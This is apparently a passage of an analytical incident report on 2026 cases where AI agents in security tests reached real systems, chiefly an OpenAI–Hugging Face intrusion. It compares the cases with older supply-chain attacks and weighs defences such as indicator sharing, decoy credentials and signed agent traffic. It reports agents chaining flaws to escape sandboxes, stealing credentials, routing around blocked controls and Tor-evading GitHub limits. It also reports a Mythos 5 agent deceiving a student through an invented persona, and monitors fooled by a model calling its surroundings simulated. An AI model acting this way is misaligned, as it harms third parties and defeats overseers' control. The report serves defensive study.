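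Paging staff would have helped only if they had acted on the alert, and in June they had let a suspicious run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Even an effective page might have come too late for the other owners. A Hugging Face worker first exposed its settings at 04:38 on 11 July, so a warning "more than a day" earlier could have come as late as the early hours of 10 July. By then the agents had root access in the Modal customer's container and were storing files at Organization 1.

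Another possible remedy is the set of instructions and software that surround OpenAI's public products. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments after the attack, these made models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside their task. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredth of that is seven. The comparison is crude because the agents relied on one another's discoveries, but one agent was enough to upload the malicious dataset.

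### The CyberGym application and the leaked credentials

If Modal's customer had closed its application to strangers, the agents would have lost their most convenient base. They would still have had the proxy and the public web tools they were using as relays, and they could have built a base elsewhere. On 26 May, agents using leaked tokens had a working relay on Hugging Face's hosting service 49 minutes after their first write to the hub.

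The later steps had alternatives too. Agents downloaded the 731 MB CyberGym file both through the proxy and through the container at Modal. According to noze, the agents enrolled one of Hugging Face's own compromised machines in the company's internal network at 21:23 on 11 July, more than a day before they enrolled the Modal container. Securing the application would therefore probably have slowed the attack without stopping it.

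The 14 user tokens were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's hub. Hugging Face could have searched public datasets for its own tokens and cancelled any it found. That would have cut off access to the accounts the agents found on 10 July, but agents had already found other leaked tokens in May. An attacker could also try to register an account.

Cancelling the leaked password at Organization 1 would have had a similarly limited effect. The agents would have lost a place to keep files, but they were also using paste sites and public datasets for storage.

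### A complete path inside Hugging Face

The path from an uploaded dataset to administrator access ran entirely through Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face could have closed it on its own. Even a perfect sandbox at OpenAI would have left the path open to everyone else who could upload a dataset.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the agents' progress through these systems into twelve steps. In ten of them, an agent read something it could already access. In the other two, it used something it had read to create a token.

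The table relies mainly on *the agent was cheating on a test*, an interpretation of Hugging Face's timeline by the security company Anzenna. The *metadata service* is a cloud provider's internal address where a machine can fetch its own credentials.

| Weakness | What fixing it would have prevented | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's settings contained production credentials | The first theft of credentials, early on 11 July | The flaw that ran commands on workers that afternoon |
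| Workers could reach the metadata service | Taking on the identity of the machine underneath | Any passwords and tokens on the worker itself |
| A storage driver's account could create containers anywhere, and no rule rejected highly privileged ones | Root access to machines by this method, and the spread across eleven of them | Control of the workers and the machine's more limited permissions |
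| One secret in the cluster held 136 keys | Getting the VPN key and a powerful connector credential in one read | Theft of keys one at a time |
| The connector's account had unrestricted administrator rights | The jump to administrator control of other clusters | Use of the VPN key and a code-repository key |

noze reports that the last weakness came from a mistake in setting up the account and gave the agents administrator access at 22:43 on 11 July. Anzenna says the agents controlled two clusters within one second, but OpenAI reports administrator access to only one.

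noze considers this one error more valuable to the agents at that moment than every zero-day in the chain. It does not explain everything they took, though. OpenAI's timeline has agents finding a private key for the code repositories at 19:32 and the VPN key at 20:18, both before they used the connector. Correcting the connector's permissions would have limited their spread between clusters, but they would still have held the keys they later used to reach the source code.

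Hugging Face could have reduced its dependence on all these settings by opening strangers' files on machines that held no production credentials and could do little except return a preview. Either flaw in the loader would then have given an attacker much less access. A compromised machine might still have exposed other users' data that passed through it.

### Would the repairs have held?

Each of these repairs is easy to choose now that the route is known, but in June the owners would have had to pick them from many other possible improvements. Ji points out in Gold that neither OpenAI nor the proxy's vendor knew about the flaw that let the agents out. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

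New flaws also kept appearing. According to OpenAI's account, agents exploited at least four flaws in the package proxy between 26 June and 13 July. The 6 July rebuild dealt only with the one that responders knew about, so it held for less than two days.

When a control blocked the agents, they changed their approach, as they did when Hugging Face's loader blocked remote addresses but not local files. Anzenna concludes that "a control that holds is not the same as a control that stops". In another case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a machine's credentials inside the cluster, but the cluster denied its requests for secrets. Agents running on the research model got further by using the machine's identity to create tokens for the storage driver.

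These examples give strong reason not to rely on repairing individual flaws, but weaker reason to doubt that removing a connection or a permission would work. OpenAI's rebuilt proxy still had its internet connection, so one new flaw in the same product was enough to restore the agents' access. If OpenAI had removed the connection, the agents would have needed a different route, and nobody can show whether they would have found one.

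Hugging Face had some controls of the stronger kind. According to Anzenna, Hugging Face's cloud permissions blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, and its main database accepted connections only from approved sources. The agents tried to connect to that database twice, and both attempts timed out.

### Containment failure or new kind of risk

Many security practitioners regard the attack as a familiar failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result", because every supposedly isolated agent could reach one shared service with network access. The SANS Internet Storm Center calls the escape "a classic containment failure". Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* lists seven steps in the attack and says that none would have seemed unusual in a security test from 2015.

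Two commentators disagree about which part failed. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the consultant Jen Waltz says that the sandbox "worked exactly as designed" and blames the environment around it. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance describes "a sandbox with a hole". OpenAI's report supports Mogull, since two agents not only got past the network rules but also broke out of their containers.

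Other specialists put more weight on what the models can now do. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that laboratories have run such tests for years, but he thinks the models have become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. He calls the incident "an inflection point in AI safety". In *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist at iximiuz Labs was unsurprised that flaws can be chained, but much more surprised that agents are already good at finding chains of several flaws. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs, quoted by solomonh in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, expects a capable model to find paths "its operators never anticipated".

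Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. Cotra expects agents to be much more capable in six months and to look for new holes if they are still inclined to cheat.

These views are mostly compatible, because a familiar weakness can become more dangerous when an attacker can try thousands of routes with little effort. SANS Internet Storm Center considers the techniques mundane but the autonomy new. It also advises scepticism about how laboratories describe such incidents, since an escape advertises how capable a model is. Both companies' investigations found direct evidence of ordinary failures in the July attack. Cotra's argument is a forecast about stronger models, and the July attack doesn't establish whether a well-isolated test would have contained them.

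### Stopping, shortening and attributing the attack

The evidence does not show that the owners needed a shared view to stop the attack. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing who was running them. OpenAI could have removed the proxy's internet connection at any time, and Hugging Face could have closed its internal path. Neither repair required another owner's logs, though it is uncertain whether either would have been enough on its own.

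The claim that a shared view would have shortened the attack is plausible, more so for OpenAI's systems than for Hugging Face's. Neither company reports that its systems had alerted staff when the agents broke in, so a system for exchanging alerts would have had little to pass on. Pooled raw logs might have helped, but someone would still have had to notice the relevant entries. Better monitoring at either company would probably have saved more time than a shared view.

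After 13 July, sharing could have made a larger difference. If Hugging Face had found the hostname of OpenAI's proxy by 13 July and been able to trace it to OpenAI, OpenAI might have learned of the attack six days before its own alert. That could have prevented the agents from taking over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July.

A shared view is most clearly needed for identifying the attacker. Hugging Face could not do this from its own investigation, and the two companies made the connection only by comparing evidence. OpenAI could have discovered its own role from its agents' transcripts, but Hugging Face had no access to them and needed OpenAI, or someone else who recognised the server, to tell it where the attack came from.

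## Do other incidents show the same pattern?

Other attacks have moved between several organisations' systems. To compare them with the July intrusion, this section looks at how many owners' systems each attack crossed, who noticed it first, what signal they noticed, how long the owners took to connect their parts of it, and what information let them do so. The closest matches are other AI evaluations from 2026. Two older cases, one in open-source software and one in a cloud email service, involved human attackers, who left defenders no transcripts.

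### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the AI company Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. They stopped all such evaluations on the first day and identified three separate incidents by the next day.

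All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds and runs security evaluations for AI laboratories. In each test, the agent had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the agent in its prompt that it had no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet, and neither company had noticed. The agent could therefore reach real systems without exploiting a flaw in the sandbox.

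In one scenario, the fictional company had the same name as a real internet domain. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. They took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another scenario, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application through well-known weaknesses. It stopped when it concluded that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise. In both cases the agent went straight from the test environment to a single victim, so neither was much of a chain.

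The third incident crossed more boundaries. Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in the simulated network that told employees to install a software package that did not exist. It registered an account at PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and published a malicious package under the missing package's name. Fifteen real systems installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. The package ran on the scanner and sent the company's credentials back to the agent, which used them to enter more of the company's systems.

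Like Hugging Face's dataset worker, the scanner opened strangers' files on a machine that could reach valuable credentials.

PyPI's security software removed the package after about an hour, so PyPI was the first to detect part of this attack. The removal did not show PyPI that the uploader was an AI agent under test, or that the agent had entered another company. Anthropic later gave PyPI indicators. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and the three victims, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April.

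Anthropic's first search also missed an incident from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Staff found it in August, in another set of runs with internet access, while collecting transcripts for the evaluation group METR. Evidence of the attack had been in Anthropic's own files for roughly seven months. In a later assessment of all four incidents, Anthropic (2026) describes widening the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

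A monitor can misinterpret a transcript. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and they would have missed the PyPI attack. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to classify the attack as harmless. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught these behaviours. OpenAI estimated that monitoring would have exposed the July attack more than a day earlier, but the agents in that attack wrote openly about attacking real systems, so the estimate may not apply to a model that reasons as Mythos 5 did.

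### One test environment, several laboratories

On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during one of its tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that a model broke into a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for operating the site.

Meta made a similar disclosure on 5 August. It said in a statement carried by The News that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. The model was Muse Spark 1.1, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).

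Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the disclosures that followed Anthropic's were about the same underlying issue. Models from competing laboratories had attacked the same real domain because they mistook it for the fictional company. Each laboratory had records of its own models' actions, but only Irregular worked with all the laboratories, so it was in the best position to notice that their models were attacking the same target.

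Irregular attributes the problem to a single scenario. That may explain OpenAI's and Meta's disclosures, but Anthropic writes that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular's post focuses on the one with the matching name.

Irregular's explanation for missing the attacks describes a base-rate problem. It found such incidents in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and the logs were full of hacking that the tests required. The attacks were so rare that even an accurate monitor would raise mostly false alerts, as with the rare disease in Axelsson's medical example.

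Checking the network would have been simpler, because any successful connection to a public address from an environment that is supposed to be sealed is a fault, whatever the agent does with it. But the owners must first agree which environments should be sealed. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with its partner. Irregular writes that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, and it now plans a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with its customers.

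### The UK AI Security Institute and a student on GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

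In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the code and posted a public warning. The agent insisted that the code was safe and created a second account in the name of an invented German engineer to support its claim. Demir told Reuters, in a story published by Carrier Management (2026), that the replies made him doubt himself. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's creator rejected the code.

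AISI discovered the activity in a different way. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. The evaluation team began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious contribution. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

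Demir probably noticed the attack first. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the run ended at its time limit, after the project's creator had refused the code a second time. AISI also says it detected the attack after the fact. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026) puts the run at 34.5 hours, part of which came after a member of the public had flagged the code.

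Demir and AISI each had only part of the evidence. Demir could read the malicious code and the false replies but thought a human hacker was behind them. AISI knew its agents were running but had not been watching what they did on GitHub. AISI made the connection by reading its own transcripts, and Demir learned that he had been arguing with an AI agent only when AISI contacted him. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that one of OpenAI's models was involved, and notified GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August.

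The two laboratories' models also came into contact on GitHub. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly visible. AISI found that one agent had posted offers to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents followed those instructions. These posts resemble the message board on OpenAI's package proxy, except that they were on a public website.

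Anthropic tested whether a warning would influence an agent, which is present at every step of its own attack. It replayed the AISI incident with changes to the notes Mythos 5 kept on its progress. Infobae reports that an explicit warning about harm to real people, given before the attack began, reduced the chance that the model would start it from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, or 5% when researchers added evidence that the developers were real.

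### From one GitHub Action to thousands of repositories

A GitHub Action is reusable automation that a software project runs when it tests or packages its code, often on machines that hold the project's credentials. On 11 March 2025, an attacker altered an Action from a project called reviewdog, and the altered version stayed in place for just under two hours. Another project, tj-actions, ran that Action in its automated tests. This probably exposed a credential that let the attacker change tj-actions' code.

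By 14 March the attacker had altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, an Action that more than 23,000 repositories used. Projects normally request an Action by a version label. The attacker pointed the existing labels at the malicious code, so many projects ran it without changing anything. The code copied credentials from the build machine's memory into the project's build log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. Endor Labs, a software security company, later counted 218 repositories that had leaked secrets.

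StepSecurity, a company that monitors build machines, noticed the attack on 14 March because `changed-files` was making an unexpected outgoing connection. Within about four days, the security company Wiz published the likely link to reviewdog. Researchers could see in tj-actions' public files that it depended on the reviewdog Action, and the malicious code in the two projects was similar.

They used public records to find this link quickly and did not need access to either project's private logs, but the start of the chain took longer to find. In April, researchers at Palo Alto Networks traced it to a token stolen from a maintainer of SpotBugs, another open-source project. The theft had gone unnoticed for months. The researchers also found that the attacker had first targeted the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

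### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China began reading email in its cloud service, Exchange Online. They used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made the company's business email service accept it too. Microsoft later explained that the email system's developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library performed the missing check. Abadi and Lamport's principle is meant to expose this kind of unverified assumption between two parts.

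The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, investigated the theft. In 2024 it reported that the hackers had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

The State Department noticed first, on 15 June, when its security staff saw unusual access to its mail. An alert they had written, based on a log of which messages someone had opened, pointed to the same problem. The alert had produced false alarms before, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. The department could see this log only because it paid for a more expensive licence. Customers with standard licences could have had their mail read in the same way without having a record of it.

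The State Department's log prompted the investigation by showing that someone was reading the department's mail, but it didn't show how. Microsoft needed about ten days to confirm how the hackers had got in. It found that they were using tokens signed with a Microsoft key, and then used its own records to find other victims by looking for the same key in requests for other customers' mail. Microsoft never established how the hackers had obtained the key, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs.

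Microsoft announced in July 2023 that it would give customers with standard licences detailed logs of email access, and more than 30 other kinds of log data, at no extra charge. It also extended the default storage period for logs from 90 to 180 days. US federal agencies had access to the expanded logs by February 2024. The logs let more customers notice a theft from their own mailboxes, but only Microsoft can search for the same forged signature across all customers' mailboxes.

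### Common features and missing cases

In all of these AI evaluations, the organisations running the tests told the others where the attack had come from, and no victim traced it to its source alone. The testers could read the agents' transcripts, but the victims of the Microsoft and tj-actions attackers had nothing similar. Reading transcripts is therefore a good way for a laboratory to discover its own accidents, but it does little to help a hub trace a criminal.

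The AI cases also share a cause unrelated to ownership. Agents often left the test when they could not complete it as intended. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's case were impossible, and Anthropic's agents could not reach their simulated targets. AISI found that faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed.

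The agents reached the internet in different ways. In OpenAI's case, they exploited an unknown flaw, while misconfigurations affected Anthropic and Meta, and a test of Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an overly permissive list of allowed destinations (EDRM, 2026). A different evaluator, Frontier Security, ran the Kimi test, according to ComplexDiscovery. AISI had opened the connection on purpose. Repairing software flaws would not have helped where the internet was already open.

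The lack of a shared view explains some of these delays much better than others. The victims in the Anthropic case had no alerts to share, and Anthropic could have found the attacks earlier by reading its own records. Irregular's customers might have benefited from comparing results, since several of their models had attacked the same domain. The Microsoft theft is the clearest case, because the useful log existed but many of the people whose mail it covered could not see it.

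These cases cannot show how common such attacks are, because they include only attacks that someone detected and disclosed. Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and found the fourth because it happened to look again. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular did not say how many incidents had occurred in total. By late October, Google and Moonshot AI had also disclosed undesired behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

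The selection also distorts the delays. If nobody has yet connected the steps of an attack, it has no measured delay, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Evaluations may be overrepresented because laboratories keep detailed records of them. The cases are also not independent, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used the same partner, Irregular. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that they did not establish an industry pattern. The later disclosures from Irregular's customers add less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

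The table counts the owner of the system where each attack began and the owners of the systems it later entered or used. The delays have different starting points because the sources do not date every attack.

| Case | Owners crossed | First to notice | Signal | Time until the owners connected it | Information that connected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Four | OpenAI in May; Hugging Face during the July intrusion | Disallowed internet access; linked security alerts | 12 days from renewed internet access on 8 July | Matching credentials, a hostname and a storage account |
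| Anthropic's first three incidents, 2026 | Two in two cases; at least three in the PyPI case | PyPI in one case; Anthropic in the others | A malicious package; a search of old transcripts | Three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic's transcripts |
| Anthropic's January incident, 2026 | At least two | Anthropic | A second look at old transcripts | About seven months | Anthropic's transcripts |
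| OpenAI and Meta tests at Irregular, 2026 | At least two | Anthropic found the open connection; Irregular then found other customers' cases | Anthropic's warning, followed by a review of logs | After that warning, 2 days for OpenAI and at most 9 for Meta | Irregular's records of the shared test |
| AISI, 2026 | AISI, GitHub and other online services | Probably Demir, then AISI | Malicious code; Tor traffic | About a week from AISI's alert | AISI's transcripts |
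| tj-actions, 2025 | At least three projects, then many repositories | StepSecurity | An unexpected outgoing connection | About 4 days to reviewdog; weeks to SpotBugs | Public code and dependencies |
| Microsoft key, 2023 | Microsoft and 22 customer organisations | US State Department | Unusual access to email | About 10 days from the department's report | Email logs and the key that signed the forged tokens |

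## What could owners share so that a chain becomes visible?

Two credentials, a server's hostname and the name of a storage account connected the investigations at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A company can send short strings like these without handing over its logs, so several proposals for shared monitoring would help companies exchange them faster or more safely. Other proposals would have owners plant false credentials, label their agents' traffic or sign the files they publish. The July 2026 timelines are detailed enough to estimate when each method would have produced a warning if the owners had already set it up.

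### Indicators through industry bodies

Many US industries have an *information sharing and analysis centre* (ISAC), a membership body through which companies exchange indicators. A member that discovers an attack sends the centre the network addresses, file hashes or account names it found, and the centre forwards them to other members, often without naming the victim. Two standards let companies automate most of this exchange. STIX is a format for describing an indicator, including what it may be evidence of and how long it stays valid. TAXII is a protocol for sending these descriptions between servers. A hub that subscribes to a feed can automatically search its logs for each new indicator.

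In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's cyber office. The centre was still unfinished the following February, when Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that an official at the cybersecurity agency CISA had described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date.

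A private group had already launched a body with the same name in October 2025, according to the press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (EIN Presswire, 2025). IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, argued for using the existing bodies instead in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* on 15 July, a day before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. By then, CISA (2025) had also published a playbook that set out a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions using that process in July.

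AI companies have their own channel for sharing security information. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to share information about flaws in AI models, threats to the models, and dangerous capabilities, according to the group's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The brief lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting threats and preparing for incidents. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's safeguards) and information about security flaws, according to the group's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*.

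This channel would have done little for Hugging Face, which, like Modal and JFrog, is not a member. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. Its definition of a threat also fits the July attack poorly, because it covers attempts to access or manipulate AI models, and in July AI models carried out the attack.

If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both belonged to the same exchange, Hugging Face could have shared its indicators when it cut the agents off on 13 July, or with its public disclosure on 16 July. If it had found the hostname of OpenAI's package proxy by then, OpenAI would have recognised it four to seven days before the companies matched their evidence. Neither company has said when Hugging Face found the hostname. An earlier match is unlikely. OpenAI had found the names of administrator accounts made by the agents on 5 July, but those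 accounts existed only on its own proxy, so the names would have matched nothing in Hugging Face's logs.

Since the attack, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other organisations have drafted a proposal for a broader exchange, introduced in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the working group would notify anyone affected and publish guidance, possibly including detection rules. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails.

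On 27 June, responders discovered that test agents were using the package proxy to reach other machines, which gave OpenAI something close to a near miss to report. OpenAI could then have warned other laboratories to check their own proxies. The report would have been little help to Hugging Face, because nothing in the alert pointed to the hub.

Another new body, the US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, handles software flaws found with AI. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes how the clearinghouse checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to vendors and operators. That could shorten the time a zero-day stays unpatched, but it would not alert a hub that someone was using a stolen token.

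### Comparing lists in private

An owner may hesitate to send indicators to a company that might turn out to be unconnected to the attack. It could send hashes instead. Both owners would run their indicators through the same hash function and compare the results, since equal inputs give equal hashes. This is reasonably safe for a long random token, because nobody can guess the token and check whether its hash is among those shared.

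Hashing does not protect values that people can guess. IPv4, the older and still common form of internet addressing, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash all of them in under five seconds, then look up each shared hash in the results. Passwords, hostnames and email addresses are vulnerable to the same attack with a list of likely guesses. Mixing a secret value into every hash keeps outsiders from doing this, but the other owner needs the same secret to make its own hashes, so it can still test guesses.

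*Private set intersection* avoids this problem by letting two owners find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Catherine Meadows published such a protocol in 1986. In a toy version, a laboratory has three credentials from its agents' files, and a hub has three it knows are stolen. Both owners first convert each credential into a small number with the same public hash function. All arithmetic is modulo 47, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 47.

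1. The laboratory picks a secret number, 3, and the hub picks 7.
2. The laboratory raises each of its hashes to the power 3 and sends the results to the hub.
3. The hub raises those results to the power 7 and returns them in the same order. It also raises its own hashes to the power 7 and sends them in a random order.
4. The laboratory raises the hub's numbers to the power 3 and looks for values that appear in both lists.

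| Credential | Holder | Hash | After the holder's secret | After both secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amber | Laboratory | 6 | 28 | 17 |
| birch | Laboratory | 9 | 24 | **18** |
| cedar | Laboratory | 8 | 42 | 36 |
| birch | Hub | 9 | 14 | **18** |
| delta | Hub | 2 | 34 | 12 |
| elder | Hub | 3 | 25 | 21 |

The order of the two secrets does not matter, because (h³)⁷ and (h⁷)³ are both h²¹. The number 18 therefore appears in both lists. It came back second in the laboratory's list, so the laboratory knows the shared credential is "birch" and can tell the hub.

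The laboratory also learns how many credentials the hub has, but not what "delta" and "elder" are. If the hub suspects that the laboratory has "amber", it can calculate the hash, 6, but it can't tell what 6 becomes under the laboratory's secret. With a modulus of 47 the hub could try every possible secret, but real systems use numbers far too large for that.

A dishonest hub could still exploit the protocol by filling its own list with guesses, such as every hostname it is curious about, and persuading the laboratory to report the matches. Limiting the length of lists reduces the damage. An ordinary server can process a million entries in minutes. Google has used a related protocol since 2019 to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords.

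Private matching between investigators would not have sped up the July match, because OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the credentials the day it found them. The protocol would have let OpenAI ask without revealing the credentials, but OpenAI already knew which company had issued them.

An automatic version could have given a warning much sooner. Suppose OpenAI had collected every string resembling a credential from its agents' messages and compared the list each hour with the tokens Hugging Face had issued. The 14 leaked user tokens appeared on the agents' message board at 09:41 on 10 July, 19 hours before a Hugging Face worker first disclosed its settings. OpenAI would have learned from a match that agents in a supposedly isolated test held other people's tokens for the hub. It would have had to exclude its own tokens, since it was also a Hugging Face customer.

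### Reporting and cancelling leaked credentials

Owners do not need private matching when a credential shows who issued it. Hugging Face's user tokens, for example, begin with a recognisable prefix, so anyone who finds one in public can send it to Hugging Face. The company already knows the token, so it learns only that the token has leaked.

GitHub automatically searches public code for strings that look like tokens, using formats supplied by the companies that issue them. When it finds a match, it sends the string and its location to the issuer, which checks whether the token is genuine and can then cancel it or warn the user. The main drawback is that cancelling a token also stops every legitimate program that uses it.

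A similar check on public datasets would have removed the 14 tokens from the July attack, possibly long before 10 July. It might not have caught the credential for the Organization 1 account, which an agent found in a public archive on 9 July. If the credential was an ordinary password, a scanner would have had no distinctive pattern to look for and no obvious company to notify.

Leak reports might also have helped after the agents broke in. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, found two public Hugging Face repositories where agents had stored tools and stolen files. Its report, carried by SC Media, lists 544 objects, of which the company retrieved 510. Its monitoring recorded uploads from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July.

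One object contained a working credential for Hugging Face's cloud account, issued at 18:01. Agents put the credential in the repository two to three hours later, and it remained valid until 00:13. For roughly three to four hours, any visitor could have copied and used it. The repositories also held a database credential with no expiry date.

According to HiddenLayer, Hugging Face sent the files from these repositories to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. If Hugging Face had also checked new uploads for its own production secrets, it could have learned on the evening of 11 July that someone had stolen them, more than a day before staff cut the agents off on 13 July. But the agents encoded much of what they stole, and a simple search would have missed those files.

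Such a scanner would itself open strangers' files, so it should run on a machine that holds no valuable credentials.

### Decoy credentials

A *decoy credential* is a fake password or token that its owner leaves where an intruder might find it. The owner never uses it, and any attempt to log in with it triggers an alert. The owner shares nothing until then, and each decoy takes little effort to make.

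Decoys are valuable because legitimate users have almost no reason to touch them. Suppose intruders try a decoy in 30% of attacks, and one in a million harmless cases triggers it. The alert then has a likelihood ratio of 300,000. One alert would raise the odds that a case is an attack from the earlier figure of 1 to 100,000 up to 3 to 1, compared with only 1.25 to 1 for three mediocre detectors at three different owners.

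The July agents would probably have used a decoy credential, because they tested the credentials they found and told one another which ones worked. They obtained a worker's settings at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04 the production credentials from those settings were on their message board. A decoy among those settings would probably have alerted Hugging Face later that day. Someone would still have had to respond, and Hugging Face's system had failed to page staff about other signs of the attack. But a rule for decoys can be very simple, because any use of one is reason to page staff.

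Owners could also plant decoys for one another. Hugging Face could have made a false user token for OpenAI to leave in a part of the package proxy that agents could read. Only someone inside OpenAI's research environment should have been able to find it, so anyone who presented it at Hugging Face would have revealed where they came from, even if they connected through a rented machine or a screenshot service. Agents were asking one another for Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 9 July. With a planted token, Hugging Face could have known to call OpenAI on 9 or 10 July, before the break-in.

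This arrangement discloses very little, but laboratories and hubs have to cooperate before anything has gone wrong, and each pair that works together needs its own decoy. An agent might also recognise a decoy, especially if its training data described them. Decoys in public places are less reliable because researchers and automated scanners also test leaked credentials. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment, but does not say whether other companies will help place them.

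### Labels on agent traffic

A website can't easily tell whether a request comes from a person, a conventional program or an AI agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, which could lead to information about the system and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treated such identifiers as part of a larger set of tools outside the agents themselves. These include separate channels for agent traffic, ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company, and ways to report incidents.

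Standards work has concentrated on signed web requests. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key and uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request, such as the destination and the time. The website checks the signature against the public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The signing technique became an internet standard in 2024, and in 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force formed a group to adapt it for bots and agents. OpenAI already signs requests from its ChatGPT agent this way.

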